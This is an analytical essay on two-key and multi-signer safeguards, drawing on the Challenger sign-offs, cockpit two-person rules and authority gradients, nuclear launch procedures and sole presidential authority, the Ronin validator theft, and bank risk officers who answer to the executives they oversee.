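Giving each signer a separate question makes it clear who should have caught a mistake, but it also removes the second check. Suppose half of the company's unsafe proposals contain chemical hazards, the other half contain electrical ones, and each signer checks for only one kind. Two careful signers would let through 10 unsafe proposals each, 20 in all, the same as one careful reviewer of everything. Two reviewers who both check everything would let through fewer unless each approved at least 45% of unsafe proposals. Separate questions are therefore worse than overlapping ones unless shared review has become very careless or specialists are much better in their own field. A company can avoid choosing between the two by having each signer answer one question in writing but letting her refuse for any reason.

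Publishing dissent has mixed results. In 1993 the Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members then became less willing to voice disagreement. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found in 2018 that less experienced members came better prepared but also conformed more, and judged that the quality of discussion improved somewhat overall. A company might get better preparation with less conformity by sending dissent to the next decision-maker without publishing it. If Kilminster had been required to attach his engineers' objection, and Marshall to forward it, Aldrich and Moore would have read the warning about the seals before Challenger launched.

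## Two people in the cockpit: presence, deference and the power to intervene

NASA's managers could have stopped the Challenger launch by withholding their approval. An airliner in flight, by contrast, keeps following the last inputs of the pilot at the controls unless someone intervenes. A colleague who sees danger must speak up and, if that fails, take the controls or let in someone who can. Being present in a cockpit is therefore a much weaker safeguard than being able to object, which is weaker than being able to block an action.

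### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf crashed it into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. According to *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigators, the captain left the cockpit while the aircraft was cruising at 38,000 feet. About half a minute later, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. Four minutes after the captain left, the cockpit buzzer sounded to request entry. The recorders then picked up intercom calls, knocking and violent blows on the door. The co-pilot answered none of them, and the aircraft hit the ground ten minutes after the descent began.

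After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators had required cockpit doors that could resist gunfire and forced entry. On this aircraft, a crew member who thought the pilots had collapsed could enter an emergency code that would unlock the door after 15 seconds. The design did not provide for a pilot who deliberately kept the crew out. A pilot inside could cancel the request by moving a switch to "lock", which also disabled the keypad for five minutes, and he could do this repeatedly.

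The co-pilot seems to have rehearsed on the outbound flight that morning, briefly selecting an altitude of 100 feet several times while the captain was out of the cockpit. The aircraft was already descending on the controllers' instructions, and their screens did not show the selected altitude. Two weeks earlier, a doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment, but nobody told the airline or the authorities.

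BEA considered doors that a pilot could open from outside with a fingerprint or a key, and moving the door so that the toilet was on the cockpit side. It recommended none of these changes because they would make it easier for attackers to enter or add cost with little benefit to security. It judged an attack from the cabin to be the greater threat.

### The rule that came, went and came back

Three days after the crash, Europe's aviation regulator, EASA (2015), recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent measures. When one pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant would usually wait in the cockpit, but not in the pilot's seat. Airlines in the United States already did this.

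In early 2016 EASA asked the industry whether the measure worked. Individual pilots, who were mostly against it, sent 86% of the 3,784 replies, so EASA also analysed a smaller sample that gave more weight to airlines, authorities and trade associations. According to EASA's *Summary of survey results on “Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation”* (2016), 81 of these 268 respondents thought the measure effective and appropriate, 165 did not, and 22 had no opinion. The survey measured opinion, and EASA warned that the respondents might not represent the industry. On 21 July 2016 EASA replaced the recommendation with one that left each airline to assess the risks and decide.

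Lufthansa, its subsidiary Germanwings and other German airlines dropped the practice in 2017. They argued that it did not make flights safer and introduced new risks, because the cockpit door stayed open longer and more people had access. Australia's regulator ended its own version the same year. According to Transportation Today, the regulator had found that the second person could distract the pilot or accidentally touch a switch, that cabin crew were away from their safety duties, and that the arrangement made it easier for an intruder to reach the cockpit.

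On 18 May 2026 EASA changed its position again. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) recommends two authorised people at all times as the "preferred approach", although a national authority may exempt an airline if it documents an equivalent level of safety. The main concern is now that a pilot might fall ill while alone, whereas previously it was suicide. In 2024 a Lufthansa aircraft flew for about ten minutes with only an unconscious co-pilot in the cockpit. EASA adds that experience in countries that require two people, including the United States, China and Japan, has not revealed risks that outweigh the benefit. It gives no figures, and such events are so rare that comparing accident rates would probably show little.

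### What a flight attendant can do

The strongest argument for the two-person rule is that the person inside can open the door. On the Germanwings flight, the captain would have had about six and a half minutes to recover the aircraft if a flight attendant had let him in when he first asked. BEA thought that another person's presence might also interrupt a suicidal pilot's narrowed thinking and so prevent the attempt.

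A flight attendant probably could not have detected the danger by watching. Without flight training, she would have seen the co-pilot turn a knob and the aircraft begin an ordinary-looking descent, and she might have learned something was wrong only when he refused to answer the captain. She could then have objected, but she could not have flown the aircraft, and she might have had to get past him to reach the door.

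The security objection to the rule is that it gives more people access to the controls, and any of them might be dangerous. ECA's *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016), a position paper from an association of European pilots' unions, complained that the industry had reacted to an extremely rare event without properly assessing the threats and risks. Airlines can reduce the added risk by screening and training the people they choose. An EASA task force reported in 2015 that it knew of no incident caused by a flight attendant's presence in a cockpit, even though many airlines had used the procedure for years. That record suggests the risk of sabotage is low, but it does not show how often the practice helps.

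Under EASA's 2026 recommendation, the second person in the cockpit operates the door, avoids distracting the pilot, raises the alarm if the pilot collapses, and stays out of the pilots' seats. EASA suggests a flight attendant with more than a year's experience at the airline, but not the most senior one, who may be needed in the cabin in an emergency.

### When the second person is a pilot

A qualified pilot can do much more, but may still fail to stop a colleague who is determined to crash. The BEA lists 12 cases since 1980, excluding terrorism, in which a crew member deliberately endangered a flight, may have done so, or was seriously affected by a mental disorder. In 1982 a Japan Airlines captain pushed the nose down just before landing in Tokyo. The co-pilot pulled back but could not overcome the captain, who was pushing with both hands, and 24 people died. In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain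 flew into the ground with his co-pilot beside him, killing 44.

EgyptAir flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic in 1999 with 217 people on board. The captain had returned to the cockpit and was trying to climb while the relief co-pilot kept pushing the nose down. American investigators blamed the co-pilot's actions but did not establish his reasons. Egyptian investigators rejected that finding and suspected a mechanical fault, according to The Free Press Journal's *EgyptAir And Germanwings Crashes Exposed Cockpit Risk* (2026).

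On 30 September 2026 a co-pilot allegedly attacked his captain with an axe on a flydubai flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv. According to Lo Nostro (2026), in *Key aircraft incidents that reshaped aviation safety rules since 9/11*, the aircraft fell 16,000 feet in 30 seconds. The two-person recommendation could not have helped, because both pilots were already in the cockpit. The flight was saved because other people got in. The Emirates' attorney-general said that a pilot travelling to operate the return flight noticed the door moving strangely and used the access code (Gulf News, *flydubai incident*, 2026). The captain said that he opened the door, the attacker shut it, and he opened it again (Khaleej Times, *What really happened aboard flydubai FZ1073 during attempted terror attack*, 2026). The investigation is unfinished, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

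Regulators rely on the second pilot when they decide who is healthy enough to fly. Under the "1% rule", they accept up to a 1% chance that a pilot will become incapacitated in a given year. A year has nearly 10,000 hours, so this comes to about one incapacitation in a million hours. The standard calculation assumes that a tenth of these happen at a critical moment, such as landing, and that the second pilot fails to recover the aircraft in one in a hundred of those cases. This gives about one fatal accident in a billion hours.

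BEA argues that this reasoning does not hold when a mental disorder leads a pilot to endanger the aircraft deliberately, because the other pilot may be unable to stop him. It suggests a limit of 0.01% for that risk, which is a hundred times stricter and so cancels the hundredfold credit for the second pilot. BEA says the target should be at least this much lower, and it may need to be lower still because a pilot who means to crash need not wait for a critical moment. BEA concedes that the target may be hard to reach, since these disorders are rare, hard to predict and easy to hide.

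### Authority gradients

Most dangerous mistakes in a cockpit are unintentional, and a colleague could correct many of them by speaking up. An authority gradient is the difference in status that makes a junior person reluctant to challenge a senior one. The psychologist Elwyn Edwards applied the idea to cockpits in the 1970s.

The best-known example is the collision of two Boeing 747s on a foggy runway in Tenerife on 27 March 1977, which killed 583 people. The KLM captain was the airline's chief 747 instructor and had recently tested his first officer on the aircraft. When the captain first advanced the throttles, the first officer told him that they did not yet have clearance from air traffic control, and the captain stopped. The controllers then gave them a route to fly after take-off but not permission to take off. The captain began his take-off run while the first officer was still reading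 the route back. The first officer did not tell him to stop, but told the controller, ambiguously, that they were "now at take-off".

A Pan American 747 was still on the runway. Its crew's warning and the controller's instruction to wait overlapped on the radio, so the KLM crew did not hear them clearly. A few seconds later the flight engineer heard another exchange and asked whether the Pan American aircraft had left the runway. The captain replied emphatically that it had, and nobody objected again.

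Rank did not completely silence the first officer, who had corrected the captain about a minute earlier, although the usual interpretation is that two juniors deferred to a famous captain. The first officer may have found it harder to correct the same man a second time. Dutch investigators put more weight than the Spanish ones on the ambiguous radio messages, and the flight engineer may have believed the captain's confident answer. Deferring to a more experienced colleague is often sensible, just as it can be sensible for a keyholder to be swayed by other people's approvals. It becomes dangerous when the senior person is confident but has no better evidence than the junior who doubts them.

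Deference also occurs under less famous captains. In a 1994 study, the American National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which it had found that the crew's actions were a cause or a factor. In 31 of them (84%), crew members had failed to monitor or challenge one another adequately. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally. Where the Board had the information, 73% of the accidents happened on the crew's first day together and 44% on their first flight together.

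These figures suggest that a captain catches a first officer's mistakes more reliably than a first officer catches a captain's. But captains may take the controls in difficult conditions, which would produce the same pattern. Because the study includes only accidents, it does not show how often a first officer spoke up and prevented one.

### Learning to object, and to take over

In December 1978 a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. His first officer and flight engineer mentioned the fuel but did not insist, and the aircraft ran out and crashed, killing ten people. The NTSB recommended training captains to draw on their crews and training the other crew members to be assertive. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and United began a comprehensive programme in 1981. This training, which airlines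 now call crew resource management, teaches crews to share information, divide tasks, question decisions and accept questions from juniors.

Graded assertiveness gives a junior pilot a series of steps for objecting. In a version by the psychologist and former airline pilot Robert Besco, she first asks a question to make sure she understands, then points out the problem, then challenges the plan, and finally gives an emergency warning. With low fuel, she might ask how long the captain intends to circle, tell him that the fuel will run out in ten minutes, and say that they must land now. The steps let her begin politely, which makes it easier to speak up, and require her to be more direct if he ignores her. If the captain still does nothing, she takes control. Many airlines tell pilots to take control when a colleague does not respond to two challenges, on the assumption that he is incapacitated.

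In an experiment published in 1971, Charles Harper and colleagues had airline captains pretend to become subtly incapacitated during simulated landings, without warning their first officers. About a quarter of the flights crashed because the first officer did not take control in time, which shows why pilots need to practise taking over. The 1% rule assumes that the second pilot fails in only one of a hundred critical cases. That may be reasonable when a captain slumps over the controls, but it looks optimistic when he merely stops responding normally.

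### What evaluations of the training show

Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of crew resource management training in 2001. Trainees generally liked it, learned from it and behaved better in simulators, but the reviewers could not say whether it made flying safer. A 2008 meta-analysis by Paul O'Connor and colleagues found only 16 studies good enough to combine. Together, those studies showed large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge.

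Comparing the accident rates of trained and untrained crews would reveal little, because accidents are rare and almost all airline pilots now receive the training. Accident rates have fallen since 1981, but aircraft, simulators and ground-warning systems also improved over that period. Pilots in a simulator also know they are being watched. Robert Helmreich and colleagues reported in 1999 that improvements in attitudes faded over time even with refresher courses, and that a small minority of pilots rejected the training. That minority may include some of the captains whom first officers would find hardest to challenge. So there is fairly good evidence that the training helps people to speak up, and it plausibly prevents accidents, but that has not been proven.

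### One pilot at the controls

EASA has also studied whether airliners could fly with fewer pilots at the controls. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would be on board, but one would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot for the whole flight.

AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reports EASA's conclusion that it could not recommend flying large airliners with one pilot without new technology and more research. According to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), the project found that current cockpits could not adequately make up for a lone pilot's incapacitation, fatigue or drowsiness, or for the loss of cross-checking. "Rules out" in that title goes too far, since the conclusion concerns existing cockpit designs. AVweb's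 *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists what EASA wants before it reconsiders extended minimum-crew rules, including systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups. These are a fair description of what the second pilot contributes besides flying.

### Being present, objecting and blocking

The cases above differ in how far the second person's power extended.

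| Second person | Could object? | Could block? |
|---|---|---|
| Germanwings captain outside the door | Only by calling and knocking | No |
| Flight attendant under EASA's recommendation | Yes | Only by letting in a pilot |
| Japan Airlines co-pilot, 1982 | Yes | Had working controls, but the captain overpowered him |
| KLM first officer at Tenerife | Yes, and did so once | Yes, by closing the throttles, at the cost of defying his captain |

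Airlines have tried to make blocking easier during the approach to landing, when there is usually a safe alternative. At many airlines, either pilot may call for a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away), and the pilot who is flying must comply. This is a halt-by-any rule, under which any one keyholder can stop an action already under way. The first officer does not have to persuade the captain or seize the controls, and if she is wrong, the airline loses only some fuel and time.

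Even so, pilots rarely use the rule. In a 2017 report for the Flight Safety Foundation, Tzvetomir Blajev and William Curtis found that crews abandoned only about 3% of the approaches that were too fast, too high or otherwise outside their airline's limits. Most of these flights landed without harm, so pilots come to think the limits are stricter than they need to be. This also makes it harder for a junior pilot to ask the captain to abandon the next such approach, because both of them expect the landing to go well.

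## The nuclear two-person rule and what each key checks

Procedures let the two Air Force officers in a Minuteman control centre check that a launch order is genuine and prevent either from acting alone, but someone else decides whether to launch. The officers sit about 60 feet underground and know almost nothing about the order beyond what it contains, whereas a first officer who calls for a go-around can see the same runway and instruments as her captain.

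### A Minuteman launch, step by step

According to *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists (Knight-Boyle, 2025), the president would order a nuclear strike by choosing from a book of prepared options, or asking for a new one, and proving his identity with a code printed on a card. The command centre at the Pentagon would then turn his decision into a message, reportedly about 150 characters long, containing the strike plan, the launch time, codes that authenticate the message and codes that unlock the missiles. The centre could send it within a minute, and the launch crews would receive it seconds later.

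In each control centre, the officers open a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one lock, so neither can reach the contents alone. The safe holds an authenticator, a code in a sealed packet, which the officers compare with the code in the message. Both must agree that the codes match.

The crew then enters the number of the strike plan, which gives the missiles their targets, and unlocks the missiles with the codes from the message. At the set time, both officers use controls that are too far apart for one person to operate. Wiese describes a key and three switches that they must turn at the same moment, and the Albuquerque Journal reports from a demonstration in California that this takes two people using both hands.

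Each crew casts one vote. Five crews share responsibility for a squadron of 50 missiles, and the missiles launch once two crews have voted. The missiles can leave their silos as little as two minutes after the crews receive the order, and nobody can recall them once launched.

Both members of a crew must agree to vote for a launch, but only two of the five crews need to vote, so a launch fails only if at least four crews hold back. Four officers could stop it by refusing if each sat in a different crew. But Knight-Boyle points out that six officers could refuse without stopping the launch if they made up three whole crews.

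Suppose each officer has a 10% chance of refusing a genuine order, independently of the others. Each crew would vote to launch 81% of the time, but the squadron would launch 99.4% of the time. If the chance of refusal were 30%, the squadron would still launch about 80% of the time. Refusals would matter more if many officers refused for the same reason, for example because they had all heard that the order was a mistake.

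Bruce Blair, a former launch officer and later a prominent critic of the system, described how a single centre could delay a launch during the Cold War. If only one crew voted to launch, its vote started a timer, and the missiles would launch when the time ran out unless another centre sent a command to inhibit them. The timer allowed for the possibility that an attack had destroyed the other centres. By Blair's account, one centre could not stop a launch that two crews supported.

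### Locks that only an order can open

Two officers who conspire can defeat a two-person rule. A permissive action link protects against this. It is a device in or attached to a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming or launching it without the right code. The code arrives with the order, so a crew that has not received an order lacks the code, even if all its members agree to launch.

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where allied forces shared control of some of them. The armed forces had resisted, partly because a faulty lock might disable a weapon in wartime. Some early versions used a combination that commanders could split between two people. The Navy resisted longest. According to Knight-Boyle, the crew of an American missile submarine could technically launch without a code from outside until 1997.

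Blair also claimed that Strategic Air Command, which ran the Minuteman force, worried that crews would not get the codes in time and so kept them all set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman. If Blair was right, the lock protected nothing for years because the organisation in charge of it cared more about being able to launch.

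The safeguards divide up as follows among the jobs that a second person can do.

| Safeguard | Job | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Two locks on the safe | Custody | One officer getting at the codes alone |
| Permissive action link | Custody | A whole crew launching without an order |
| Sealed authenticator | Authentication | A false order |
| Two officers working through one checklist | Verification | A slip, or a deliberate wrong step |
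| Votes from two crews | Custody | One crew launching by itself |

Air Force Instruction 91-104 says the "two-person concept" is meant to prevent a single individual from launching a nuclear weapon by accident or out of malice. None of the checks involves judging whether the launch is wise. Air Force rules also require each person to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorised, a standard that a flight attendant standing in for an absent pilot could not meet.

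### Major Hering's question

In late 1973, when Richard Nixon was in the middle of the Watergate scandal, an Air Force major named Harold Hering was training to be a Minuteman missile officer. He asked how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president".

The Air Force took Hering off the course. When he did not get an answer that satisfied him, he asked for other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him. It told a board of inquiry that a launch officer does not need to know whether an order is lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". He lost his case, and the Air Force discharged him in 1975 for failing to show "acceptable qualities of leadership".

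General Russell Dougherty later claimed that Hering had attached his own conditions to turning the key. Hering denied this and said he would have obeyed, but with a troubled conscience unless he knew what checks there were on the president. The Air Force had a reasonable case against letting crews decide whether to launch, because they sit underground and don't know why an order was given. But if Hering's version is right, he was asking whether anyone above him was in a position to judge the order, and the Air Force could have answered that without giving him a veto.

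### One person's decision

The US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), he may ask his military advisers for their views, but they must then transmit and carry out his order. Knight-Boyle adds that he could order a strike even if every adviser objected.

Harry Truman wanted to keep generals from using atomic bombs on their own initiative, and in 1948 his National Security Council gave the decision to the president. During the Cold War, speed became the main argument for leaving it with the president. A president who learned of incoming missiles would have less than ten minutes to decide before he risked losing the ability to respond.

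In 1959 Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain commanders use nuclear weapons after a major attack if they could not reach him in time. This created the conditions for the unilateralist's curse, because any one of these commanders could have acted on a mistaken belief. Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned in 1961 that a subordinate commander could start a nuclear war by himself. Lyndon Johnson cut back these powers in 1968, and the last formal delegation seems to have ended in 1992. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually concluded that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Giving the decision to the president alone reduces the risk from reckless generals but leaves the risk of a reckless president.

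### Refusing an unlawful order

American service members must obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. An officer who refuses a lawful order faces up to five years' confinement, or possibly death in wartime. Military lawyers review prepared strike options in advance against the law of armed conflict, which requires an attack to be necessary and proportionate and to distinguish military targets from civilians.

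Kehler told Knight-Boyle that if a president had called unexpectedly and asked for a strike, he would have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and vital national interests were at stake. If not, he would have tried to slow things down, telling the president "we need more information" before ever saying no. General John Hyten, who later held the same post, said publicly in 2017 that he would tell a president if an order was illegal, and that they would then work out lawful alternatives.

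These assurances are most convincing when an order arrives in peacetime for no apparent reason, because the officers would have time to object and an obvious ground for doing so. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, told Knight-Boyle that he worried much more about an erratic president in a war, when an order is easier to justify legally. In his example, a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if the planners could show that it would save 170 million Americans.

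The law therefore lets officers at the command centre refuse an order because it is illegal but not because it is reckless. A company reviewer who may check only whether a product meets the written thresholds has a similarly narrow veto. Missile crews can hardly refuse even on legal grounds. The political scientist Peter Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that people at their level presume an order from the proper authority to be legal.

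Senior officials have twice tried to add themselves informally to the process for launching nuclear weapons. In 1974 the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, worried by Nixon's behaviour, told military officials to check with him or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, before acting on a nuclear order. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked officers in the nuclear chain to call him if Donald Trump gave a nuclear order. Neither man had any legal power to stop a launch. Their instructions might have delayed one long enough for an argument, but only if subordinates followed them over the president's direct order.

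### The debate in 2026

The war with Iran made the question urgent again. On 7 April 2026 Trump posted that "a whole civilization will die tonight". Later that month Larry Johnson, a former CIA analyst, claimed that Dan Caine, the current chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had blocked Trump from using the nuclear codes. The chairman has no formal power to do that. The White House denied the claim, and International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* found no independent confirmation.

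Slovic and McDermott argued in May that the war had raised the risk of an unwise use of nuclear weapons (*Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, 2026). In June, a Los Angeles Times opinion article, *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026), argued that an officer's refusal probably could not stop a president willing to replace anyone in his way. It called for consultation with senior cabinet members and congressional leaders where time allows. By 1 November, more than 200 organisations had urged Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran (Kyrylenko, *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran*, 2026).

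The best-known bill, from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, would forbid spending federal money on a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Sirota, in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, writes that besides limiting the president, the bill seems to empower military leaders to reject a first-strike order that comes without proof of congressional authorisation. That could be its most useful effect, because an officer who now has to weigh proportionality under pressure would only have to verify that Congress had voted, which is far easier.

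The text Sirota quotes also gives two officials more power than its supporters usually mention. It counts any strike as first use unless both the defense secretary and the chairman have confirmed to the president that a nuclear strike has hit the United States or its allies. If either withheld confirmation, the president could not lawfully retaliate without Congress. Read literally, the bill would also rule out launching while enemy missiles were still in the air.

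A bill from Representative Scott Peters would instead require the defense secretary to certify that an order for a first strike is valid and legal. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security scholars, had proposed in 2017 that the attorney general also certify legality, except when the country was under attack.

Knight-Boyle doubts that such schemes would work. Officials would have to decide in a crisis whether an attack had begun, and a president could argue that Congress was limiting his powers as commander in chief, which the Constitution does not define. A second keyholder might be dead or unreachable, or might disagree, leaving the country unable to respond. A defense secretary appointed by the president would be a weak check on him. She concludes that sole authority may be the best system available as long as nuclear weapons exist.

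Her point about an unreachable keyholder is strong for retaliation, where a delay could mean losing the chance to respond. It is much weaker for an unprovoked first strike, since there is usually time to find someone else and not launching is generally safer. A rule limited to first strikes of that kind would sacrifice little speed, though lawyers would still argue about where it applies. Such a rule has not advanced in Congress. *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*, a Common Dreams opinion article, counted 26 House and 7 Senate co-sponsors for the Markey–Lieu bill after its reintroduction in January 2025, and no hearings.

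### A key in another government's hands

Between 1959 and 1963 the Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles in eastern England. A 1958 agreement required the British and American governments to decide jointly on any launch. A British officer's key controlled the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead, which remained in American custody.

As in a Minuteman crew, each officer waited for an authentic order and turned his key when it came. But the orders came from two governments, each of which could decide for itself whether a launch was wise, so the keys enforced a real veto for each. The drawback was that either government could have made all 60 missiles useless by refusing or by being too slow. NATO and the United Nations later split authority over air strikes in Bosnia in a similar way.

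Britain did not always insist on a key. When American cruise missiles arrived in 1983, Margaret Thatcher's government relied on an understanding that their use would be a joint decision. It could have had a physical second key by buying the missiles, but thought the cost unjustified. Critics replied that the Americans could ignore an understanding in an emergency, but not a lock.

### The submarine B-59

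On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships tracked a Soviet submarine, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's crew was exhausted, the heat on board was severe, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, had no contact with Moscow.

Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer on board, later recalled that Savitsky thought war might already have started and ordered the torpedo made ready. Savitsky then spoke to Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, and Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, and decided to surface.

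In the best-known version of the story, all three officers had to agree before firing, and only Arkhipov refused. On the other submarines in the group, according to this version, the captain and the political officer could decide together, but Arkhipov's presence meant that he had to agree too. Orlov, however, remembered a consultation, not a vote. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, remembered an admiral telling the captains before they sailed that they could use the weapon if an attack holed the hull, which suggests that the decision was the captain's. Other evidence indicates that the captains needed an order from Moscow. Arkhipov said in 1997 that the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights and fired past them, which the captain could have mistaken for an attack.

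The surviving recollections, most of them recorded decades later, don't establish whether the three-man rule existed. If it did, Arkhipov's refusal was a judgment veto, perhaps the most important one ever used. If it did not, he gave good advice to a captain who was free to ignore it. Either way, the officers had evidence to judge, because they could hear the explosions and discuss what they meant. Savitsky also had reason to listen to Arkhipov, who held the same rank, had a senior post in the brigade and had earned a reputation for steadiness in a reactor accident on another submarine the year before.

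## Two keyholders who answer to the same superior

Arkhipov could argue with Savitsky as an equal because his post did not depend on Savitsky's goodwill. Many second keyholders, however, depend on the person whose plans they are supposed to check. A company may require both its head of engineering and its head of safety to approve a product, but the chief executive usually hired them both and may want the launch more than either of them does.

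The argument that such a pair amounts to a single key has four steps:

1. A second key adds protection only if its holder would sometimes refuse a proposal that the first holder approves.
2. A superior over both keyholders can influence whether they refuse, because he can choose them, reward them, give them orders and replace them.
3. If he wants a proposal approved, he will use that power, or the keyholders will expect him to, and neither will refuse.
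4. So when he is wrong to want it, two keys are no more likely to stop it than one.

The first step must be true, because two reviewers who always reach the same verdict approve exactly what one would. The second is true of most organisations, though to different degrees. The third is the weakest, because the superior may not know or care about a proposal, and a subordinate may have a stronger reason to refuse than to please the superior.

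Even if every step of the argument holds, its conclusion covers only the superior's own mistakes. In the company with 1,000 proposals, suppose the chief executive openly backs 10 of the 100 unsafe ones and neither reviewer will refuse him. The two reviewers judge the other 90 independently and pass about 4 of them, so about 14 get through in total. One reviewer would have passed 28. The second key still prevents about 14 false approvals, but none of them is among the chief executive's ten, and a third reviewer under the same boss would not stop those either. If each reviewer instead refused three of the ten, independently of the other, only about five of the ten would pass.

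Two missile officers both answer to the president, but neither can launch alone. Requiring two bank clerks to open a vault makes it hard for one of them to rob it, even if they have the same manager. A common superior is a problem when the second key is meant to check that superior.

### Five ties

Five ties can bind a keyholder to a superior.

A superior who chooses the keyholders can influence their decisions before any proposal arrives, without anyone feeling pressured. A chief executive who picks a safety chief because she shares his optimism will get sincere approvals from her.

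Pay includes bonuses and promotion as well as salary. A risk officer whose bonus rises with sales has a financial stake in the business she is supposed to restrain.

Removal, the power to dismiss or transfer a keyholder, lets the superior threaten the holder or give the key to someone else. If each successive holder has a two-thirds chance of refusing, a superior who keeps replacing them will meet two refusals on average before somebody agrees, so refusals can delay him but not stop him. He may not have to dismiss anyone. When Allan McDonald refused to sign for the Challenger launch, his company sent a vice president's signature instead.

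Instruction is the power to tell a keyholder how to decide. If she must obey her superior, he in effect holds her key as well as his own.

The fifth tie is dependence on the superior for information. A keyholder who learns about a proposal only from the superior or the superior's staff can judge only what they choose to pass on, and so can be misled even if free of the other four ties.

A keyholder may still refuse when somebody outside the organisation also has power over her. An engineer or accountant who signs a false statement can lose a professional licence that the employer does not control. A law may make the approval a crime. A refusal that becomes public may also harm the superior more than giving way to her would.

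### Five signatures from one company

The game company Sky Mavis built the Ronin network for its online game Axie Infinity. Players moved cryptocurrency in and out through a bridge, which released money only if five of nine computers, called validators, signed the withdrawal. On 23 March 2022, thieves forged two withdrawals worth an estimated $622 million in total (Fortune, 2022).

*Back to Building*, Ronin's account of the theft, explains that the attackers deceived a Sky Mavis employee and used his access to reach the company's systems. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, so this gave the attackers four signatures. The fifth came from a validator belonging to the Axie DAO, an organisation linked to the game. In November 2021, when the network was overloaded, the DAO had let Sky Mavis sign some transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the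 permission.

In principle, a thief had to break into five validators. Sky Mavis ran four of them, so he had to break into only two organisations, and the forgotten permission reduced that to one. The attack didn't require anyone at Sky Mavis to be dishonest, because whoever took over the company's systems gained control of all five keys. The Bybit signers at least held separate keys, although they all trusted the same display.

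Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), its first public notice, explains that the threshold was low because some validators had fallen behind or got stuck, and a stricter rule risked holding up genuine withdrawals. After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight. Under that rule, the attackers would have needed three more signatures. Sky Mavis also blamed the small number of validators and planned to add many more. More validators help only if different people run them, because a company with 11 validators out of 21 could outvote everybody else.

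### Risk officers in banks

Banks commonly describe their controls as three lines of defence. The first is the staff who make loans and sell products, the second is a risk department that sets limits and challenges those staff, and the third is the internal auditors, who check the other two. The head of the second line is often called the chief risk officer. In a survey by Bank Director, a publisher for bank boards, 81% of respondents said this officer reports directly to the chief executive.

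Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, shows what can go wrong when a risk officer reports to the executive whose business they oversee. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without customers' permission, perhaps 3.5 million by the bank's later count. Carrie Tolstedt ran the retail bank and was responsible for the sales targets, and the retail bank's own risk officer reported primarily to her. The central risk department had only limited authority over the division. After an investigation, the bank's independent directors faulted Tolstedt in a 2017 report for resisting scrutiny from outside the division.

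The internal auditors reported to a committee of the board, not to Tolstedt. They still generally concluded that the controls for catching such misconduct worked. Their independence left them free to investigate why there was so much of it, but they did not do so and did not think it was their job.

A risk officer who does object can lose the job. Paul Moore, former head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that the chief executive, James Crosby, had dismissed him after he warned that the bank was growing too fast. Crosby denied wrongdoing, and a review that HBOS commissioned from the accounting firm KPMG did not support Moore's claims. By the time Moore testified, HBOS had nearly collapsed and a rival had taken it over.

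### Does it help to report to the board?

If the chief executive is the danger, one remedy is to have the risk officer report to the board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared 85 large American banks, using reporting lines from 2006 and share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. After adjustment for differences such as size and capital, banks whose risk officer reported to the board returned about 24 percentage points more than the rest of the sample, and banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive returned about 28 points less. The pattern was the same for profits.

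Giving the risk officer a seat on the bank's executive board made no measurable difference. Having a risk committee of directors was associated with worse returns, but the association turned positive when the committee met more than an estimated six or seven times a year.

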